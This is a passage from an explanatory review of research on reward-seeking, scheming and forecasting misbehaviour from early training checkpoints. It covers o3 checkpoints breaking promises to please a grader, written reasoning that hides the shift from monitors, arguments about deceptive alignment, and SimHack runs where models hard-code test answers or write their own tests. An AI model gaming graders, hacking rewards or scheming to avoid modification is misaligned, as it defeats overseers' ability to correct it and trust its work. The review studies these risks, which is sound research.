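| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. But the late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the same 87% rate before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion did not make it less honest. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

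The increase might also occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better or recall them better during a task. The flat results for the other parties are only partial evidence against this. Recalling the parties' views more accurately would not create a preference between users and EU law in a model that has none, but it would make even a small, constant preference for the grader easier to see.

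The model's written reasoning would have revealed the change less clearly. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%. These rates differed little between the early and late checkpoints, but the honesty test found a large difference. A developer who monitored only what the model wrote could have concluded that little had changed.

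Training a model to hack its reward can also make it more of a reward-seeker, although the two traits are different. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

There are signs of a similar trend at Anthropic. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between environments that are easier and harder to hack, and that this distinction grew over training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so at least some of that reward depended on the representation. A developer who removed the representation might therefore lose some performance too.

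### The attempt on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, but it did not appear. Olmo 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with published checkpoints from before and after its main stage of reinforcement learning. That stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check the answers. Using broadly the same method, vigji taught each checkpoint what its grader likes and what someone else likes through synthetic documents. vigji did the work during a training course and published the code, documents and results.

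The two models were trained differently before the comparison began. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation before RLVR. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model says it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference optimisation and rose again with RLVR. If reward-seeking follows a similar pattern, the preference stage could have made it rare just before reinforcement learning started. A trait that starts rarer can take far longer to spread, as the table of invented numbers illustrates.

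The length of the run may also matter. Olmo 3.1 had the same earlier training as Olmo 3 plus about three more weeks of RLVR, and it mentioned being tested roughly twice as often as Olmo 3 did. A model needs some idea that a grader exists before it can try to satisfy it, but recognising a test is not the same as seeking reward. The o3 study compared an early and a late stage of a long run, whereas the Olmo study compared the model before and after a run that its developers later extended. If reward-seeking grows slowly at first, the Olmo run may have ended before the growth became visible.

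The method could also explain the difference. The model has to connect the documents with its own idea of its grader, and a model with less information about its training might learn the facts without applying them to itself. Even with OpenAI's models, Højmark and colleagues had trouble getting the new beliefs to affect behaviour. They changed the standard procedure to make the beliefs more prominent, but in some environments their models still seldom recalled them.

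It is also possible that RLVR does not make Olmo a reward-seeker. The result is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but Olmo 3 does not fit that description on this test. Repeating the test on Olmo 3.1 would be a good next step, since its longer training run would be the main difference between the two models.

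### Which goal forms first, and does it last?

The order in which a model learns its goals matters most in arguments about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because this helps it pursue a different goal later. It seeks the grader's approval as a means to that goal, for example to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from valuing approval for its own sake.

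The 2023 essay *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* argues that a model will probably learn the intended goal before any conflicting long-term goal. Pretraining teaches a model a great deal about what people want, so it should understand the intended goal before it has long-term goals of its own or knows much about its training. Updates can then lead it directly to that goal. Once the model pursues the intended goal, it already earns high reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change goals. To become deceptive, a model would need to have a conflicting long-term goal and understand how to protect it before learning the intended one.

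Joseph Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes two ways a model could come to scheme, which means seeking high reward in training to protect a long-term goal. The model might form the goal by accident and later realise that high reward would help to protect it. Training could also produce such a goal late in training, because a model that has one would work hard for reward. Carlsmith estimated the probability of scheming at roughly 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models that are capable of it.

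Much of the disagreement is about whether a different motivation would still get more reward once the model has the intended goal. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, no other motivation has an advantage, and the intended goal can last. But real graders make mistakes, and a model that predicts those mistakes can get slightly more reward. With the same invented constant as before, a trait with a reward advantage of only 0.01 would spread from 1% to half of replies in about 5,400 batches. The intended goal could therefore form first and last a long time before another motivation replaces it. A developer could prevent this by improving the grader or by stopping training before the other motivation spreads.

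The o3 results show that a model's tendency to side with the grader can still change after the early part of reinforcement learning. This is a reason not to rely on an early checkpoint to predict what the finished model will aim at. But the results don't show that the model first learned an intended goal and later lost it, because the early checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning and already sided with the grader by 16 points on the honesty test. The run also had no safety training, so it didn't test whether a goal that developers had deliberately trained would persist.

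The results do not show why the model seeks reward either, because it would side with the grader whether approval was its goal or only a means to another goal. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning recalls that many people found it less worrying because the model seemed to care only about reward in the current episode. If so, the problem would be different from scheming, but it would still matter wherever the grader is absent or easy to fool.

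Smaller experiments do not settle which kind of goal a model learns first. In the gridworld, for instance, the agents learned to head for the corner before they learned to seek the cheese, so the intended goal came second. But those agents had no pretraining and no concept of a grader, and both sides' arguments depend on what a model already understands when its goals form.

Safety training after a capabilities run adds another uncertainty, since it could remove reward-seeking or only hide it. The same researcher thinks the tendency was "definitely not completely undone" in o3, and considers the biggest open question to be how much of it was only masked. To test whether an intended goal lasts, researchers would need a run that trains for that goal from the start. They could then test the model with the contrasting beliefs before reinforcement learning begins, at several points during it,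 and after any later safety training.

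## Forecasting later behaviour from early checkpoints

A developer who could forecast a run from an early checkpoint would know whether to stop, continue or change the data. A useful forecast specifies the next behaviour, the range of steps in which it should appear, and a probability. "The model will become less aligned" is too vague to check. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and shows that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in quite different ways.

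Forecasters can extend a trend that is already visible by assuming that its curve will keep its shape. If a behaviour has not appeared yet, there is no curve to extend, so the evidence has to come from inside the network, from other runs, or from another behaviour that tends to appear earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, found that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. Researchers studied a finished network, worked out what had changed, and then looked for signs of that change in the saved checkpoints, so they knew what to look for, whereas a forecaster would not.

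### Testing for each solution separately

If a developer already knows which two solutions are competing, the simplest method is to test for each one at every checkpoint. Nguyen and Reddy measured in-context learning with new items, and memorisation with familiar items that had no match in the context. They also derived a rough relation between the two losses, which holds once in-context learning is working well:

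loss on the memorisation test ≈ −½ log(loss on the in-context test)

If the in-context loss rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the memorisation loss should fall from about 3.5 to 2.3. The network would still label new items almost perfectly, so accuracy alone would not reveal the change. Losses in the training runs followed this relation closely while in-context learning faded. But the relation links one loss to another, not to a training step, so it can't show when the crossover will come.

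The choice of score also affects how early a trend becomes visible. Suppose a test accepts a ten-token answer only if every token is right. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 passes 0.1% of the time, compared with 11% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95. The pass rate seems to jump, while the probability per token rises steadily and would have been easier to extrapolate. Barez and colleagues conclude that this explains some but not all of the sudden abilities researchers have reported, because other jumps also appear in continuous measures.

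Average loss is a poor substitute for a test of the specific behaviour. When language models learn to use earlier text, the overall loss curve shows only a small bump. The change is much clearer in the difference between the loss on the 500th token and the loss on the 50th, which measures how much the extra context helps.

All these tests require knowing what the later solution will be. In one study of grokking, researchers worked out how a trained network did modular arithmetic, then measured that circuit in earlier checkpoints. The circuit had been growing throughout the long plateau before the network could handle new examples. This is good evidence that warning signs can exist, but the researchers could define the measure only because they had the finished circuit.

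According to Barez and colleagues, fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the size of this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Researchers fitted that relationship in small models and used it to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. A developer could try to forecast a harmful behaviour the same way, by fine-tuning copies of an early checkpoint. But even if a copy learns the behaviour easily, the original run may not develop it.

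### Measuring learning speeds elsewhere

Nguyen and Reddy used the memorisation speed of separate MLPs to successfully predict how the threshold for in-context learning grows with context length. The theory predicts only the growth, so one measured threshold has to set the scale. Given a threshold of about 10,000 items for a context of 100, the theory predicts about 27,000 for a context of 200.

The method works if the isolated part learns as fast as it would inside the full network. It would have failed in the 2025 experiment by Singh and colleagues, where in-context learning emerged quickly on ordinary data but stalled when the researchers isolated it. Someone who timed it in isolation would have predicted that it would emerge very late, if at all. Language model developers also don't know how to separate the part that refuses harmful requests and train it alone.

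In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) learned the rates from complete runs of a small model, without isolating anything, and used them to forecast runs of a larger one. The models were trained by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems in two environments, each with a loophole. In one, the model could write the function that tested its own code. In the other, it could see some example tests and write code that just returned their answers.

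The researchers defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half the sampled replies exploit the loophole. Their simulator does not model the network's weights. For each programming problem, it keeps the probabilities of a correct reply, a hack and anything else, and then repeats these steps:

1. Sample replies to a batch of problems from the current probabilities.
2. Compare each reply's reward with the others for the same problem.
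3. Shift the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch, by amounts learned from the earlier runs.

Running the simulation many times gives a distribution of onset steps. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulation to 10 runs of Qwen3-0.6B and tested it on eight new training recipes for Qwen3-4B, with 10 real runs of each. For comparison, they used five of each recipe's real runs to predict the other five.

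| Basis of the forecast | Typical error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to the smaller model | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulation could beat real runs because onset varied so much between runs of the same recipe that the median of five real runs was a noisy estimate. The simulator could produce 100 runs for each recipe.

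The study also shows that a behaviour's frequency at the start of training is a weak guide to later behaviour. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway point. In the environment with visible tests, honest but wrong solutions that happened to pass were fairly common at first and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding took over. The order of the problems and the number of replies per problem also affected when hacking began. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with four new orderings chosen using the simulator than with four ordinary ones.

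The forecasts cover a kind of hacking that the researchers had already seen and could detect automatically. The new recipes drew on the same pool of problems, and both models came from the same family. If a run never reached the halfway point, the researchers counted its last step as the onset, so the errors depend partly on how long the runs lasted. A simulator with a fixed list of behaviours also can't predict behaviours outside it.

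### Complexity estimates as monitors

The local learning coefficient measures the complexity of a network's current solution, so it could reveal a change in that solution without a test for a particular behaviour. In the gridworld, Elliott and colleagues found that estimates of the coefficient rose sharply whenever the agents changed policy. Such rises detect a change as it happens, but Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

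The free energy formula predicts when a Bayesian learner will switch from one solution to another, but it requires the loss and complexity of both. Early in a run, a developer has only the current solution. Estimating the complexity coefficient also takes a lot of compute. For each checkpoint, Elliott and colleagues ran five sampling chains of 6,000 steps each, with 4,800 gridworld layouts per step, or 144 million layouts in all.

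They came closer to a forecast with a formula based on the training settings instead. It gives the step at which agents stop moving up or left at random and start to head for the corner:

step ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

where α is the share of episodes with random cheese placement and γ is the discount rate. The formula explains 99.3% of the variation in the timing, with a worst error of 9.1%. However, the researchers fitted it to the runs they already had and did not test it on new settings.

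The formula can also predict a switch that never happens. With α at 0.7 and γ at 0.99, it predicts a switch at about step 1,810, but agents with those settings skipped the corner-seeking stage altogether. It also predicts a later switch as α rises, although the paper argues that more random placement should strengthen the incentive to switch. A close fit to past timings therefore doesn't show that the formula captures the cause.

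Complexity estimates may be more useful for finding changes that nobody thought to test for. Barez and colleagues describe a study that estimated the complexity of each attention head in a two-layer transformer. The heads developed distinct patterns during training, which led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described. So far, this has worked only in very small models.

### Early behavioural signs

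A harmless or less serious behaviour might be an early sign of a worse one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for such a sign while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA. They used medical and mathematics data, each in normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions. Every two steps, another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for hallucination (made-up facts) and for malice.

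With the misaligned medical data, the hallucination score rose almost immediately and peaked at about 95, while malice came later. The researchers report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints and suggest that developers could use this time to stop the run or correct the data.

The reported lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints is doubtful. The study's slides show hallucination rising from step 2 and malice from steps 14 to 16. With a checkpoint every two steps, that is a gap of six or seven checkpoints, while a lead of 18 to 22 would be 36 to 44 steps. The researchers may have measured between other points on the curves, but the slides don't include their method. A developer who relied on the longer figure could act too late.

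The hallucination score may also largely measure progress on the training task rather than serve as a separate warning sign, because a model trained on false medical answers is learning to state falsehoods. If so, the result would resemble Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models learn most of the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned.

In mathematics, hallucination scores rose above 60 but malice stayed close to zero, so the warning sign was a false alarm. According to the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment*, hallucination is an earlier and more reliable signal than malice in medical fine-tuning, but a developer working in a new domain would not know whether to expect the medical pattern or the mathematical one. The study covers one model and two domains, and Park and colleagues did not test whether stopping at the warning would have prevented the malice.

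Combining several signs may help. Barez and colleagues cite a predictor of reward hacking that uses the reward model's uncertainty, how far the trained model has drifted, and how varied its outputs are. Its ROC-AUC is 0.82, which means that it gives a random case that led to hacking a higher risk score than a random case that did not 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores could help a developer decide which runs to inspect, but they would be a weak basis for declaring a run safe.

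Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after narrow fine-tuning. They recorded the original model's internal activity as it read each question, and this activity explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores. This suggests that some of the pattern is present before fine-tuning starts. But they fitted their predictor to scores from fine-tuned models, so the method requires a completed run, and it doesn't predict when the behaviour will appear.

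### Extending the path of the weights

Another approach is to forecast the weights themselves. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning and split the change in each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size:

change = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern combines two directions, u and v, and σ gives its strength. The researchers kept only the first pattern, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the original model. This recovered 99.17% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. Supervised fine-tuning did not show this result because its gains were spread over many patterns.

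The main direction also followed a nearly straight path during reinforcement learning. A linear fit between its position and the model's accuracy had an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit. Cai and colleagues used this linear pattern to extend the path from partly trained versions of Qwen3-8B. The table gives average scores on six reasoning tests for three reinforcement learning algorithms.

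| Algorithm | Forecast from 10% of training | Actual score at 40% | Forecast from 40% | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 43.4 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The forecasts from 40% of training came within about two points of the finished model. Those from 10% fell 7 to 8 points short, so the path was too curved early in training to forecast accurately from that point.

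The method also predicts the weights for a given score rather than for a given training step. The target is a relative accuracy of 1, and the paper elsewhere defines relative accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. If the term means the same here, the researchers needed the finished model's score to make the forecast. The result would still show that the path is simple, but a developer in the middle of a new run would have to guess the target score.

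### Why predictable task scores may not help with safety

Cai and colleagues tested reasoning, which is what the training rewarded. The main direction could carry nearly all the reasoning gains while safety depends on the smaller patterns they discarded. Springer and colleagues found that safety can be far more sensitive to some directions in the weights than to others. As an invented example, suppose a discarded change is 5% as large as the main one, but safety is 1,000 times as sensitive to it. Since the damage grows with the square of the change, the discarded part would do 0.05² × 1,000 = 2.5 times as much damage as the main part. A direction that captures 99% of the reasoning gain could therefore miss much of the change in safety.

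Behaviour can also change suddenly even when the weights move in a straight line. As in the earlier examples, if the log-odds of a harmful reply rise steadily, the rate of harmful replies barely changes at first.

In the SimHack environments, a correct solution and a successful hack earn the same reward, so even a perfect forecast of the reward curve would not show which one the model had learned. A forecast of training reward can also overestimate progress on new problems. In two of the models covered by *Predictable GRPO* (2026), a mathematical study of reward curves, the reward on held-out problems lagged behind the training reward throughout the run, even though both curves measured the same kind of task.

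### When runs of the same recipe split

Even a good theory may be unable to forecast a single run. The time needed to acquire in-context learning depends exponentially on the starting value β₀, so if β₀ is normally distributed across runs, a few runs will take far longer than the typical one. Nguyen and Reddy found this long-tailed pattern when they trained about 100 networks for each context length.

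Near the threshold, small differences decide whether the ability appears at all. Take the earlier example in which memorising leaves 300 units of useful learning time. The formulas then give these times:

| β₀ | Training time until in-context learning appears |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 346 |
| 0 | 541 |
| −0.1 | 771 |
| −0.2 | Never |

If β₀ had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), about 27% of runs would never acquire in-context learning. The average time to acquire it would be misleading, because it would either leave out those runs or include an arbitrary time for each of them.

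Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random seeds, using 9,666 items, close to the threshold. Some networks acquired in-context learning fairly early, a few acquired it later, and others had not acquired it when training ended, after up to 450,000 steps. The best forecast for a new run of this kind gives the probability that the ability will appear, such as 60%, and a range of steps in which it should do so.

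An early checkpoint contains more information than the recipe alone, because it shows the state this particular run has reached. A researcher could read β directly in the small network, but nobody knows which numbers to read in a large model. The order of the remaining data can also still affect the outcome.

Researchers can test how far a checkpoint determines the final solution by forking the run. They start several continuations from the same checkpoint, change only the random seed or the order of the data, and compare the results. In experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, continuations from very early checkpoints could end in different solutions, while those from later checkpoints ended in closely connected ones. While continuations can still diverge in this way, even a perfect understanding of the checkpoint could support only a probabilistic forecast.

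Random seeds probably affect some behaviours more than others. Barez and colleagues cite a study of language model pretraining in which most abilities appeared at similar stages in different runs, although a few runs differed substantially. Those exceptions are a problem for safety because a rare outcome can be the important one. If 10% of runs go wrong, there is a 59% chance that five test runs will all look fine. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29 runs, which is unaffordable for a large model.

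### A test that would count

In a convincing test, researchers would record a forecast at an early checkpoint and be unable to change it afterwards. The forecast would state the behaviour they expect, how they will measure it, the range of training steps in which it should appear, and its probability. They would then train well past the normal stopping point, with the learning rate high enough for the model to keep changing.

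They would repeat this with many seeds and at least two model sizes, fitting the method on the smaller models and testing it on the larger ones. Some runs should use data that are not expected to produce the behaviour, because otherwise a method that always predicts it would look perfect. The mathematics runs in the hallucination study served this purpose and revealed the false alarm.

The researchers could score each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if the behaviour appeared, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Suppose the behaviour appears in 30% of runs. Predicting 30% every time gives an average score of 0.21, and predicting that it will never appear gives 0.30. To show that an early checkpoint adds information, a method would have to score below 0.21 by giving higher probabilities to the runs that later show the behaviour. It should also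 beat a forecast made by extending a straight line through the early test scores.

Deng and colleagues met several of these requirements for reward hacking, a behaviour relevant to safety. They forecast it without using any training data from the target runs, gave a distribution of onset steps, and tested the forecast across seeds on a larger model. But they forecast from the starting model and the training recipe, so their work does not show what an early checkpoint would add. They also knew from earlier runs which kind of hacking to expect. A harder test would leave one loophole out of the reference runs and check whether the method could still predict its use.
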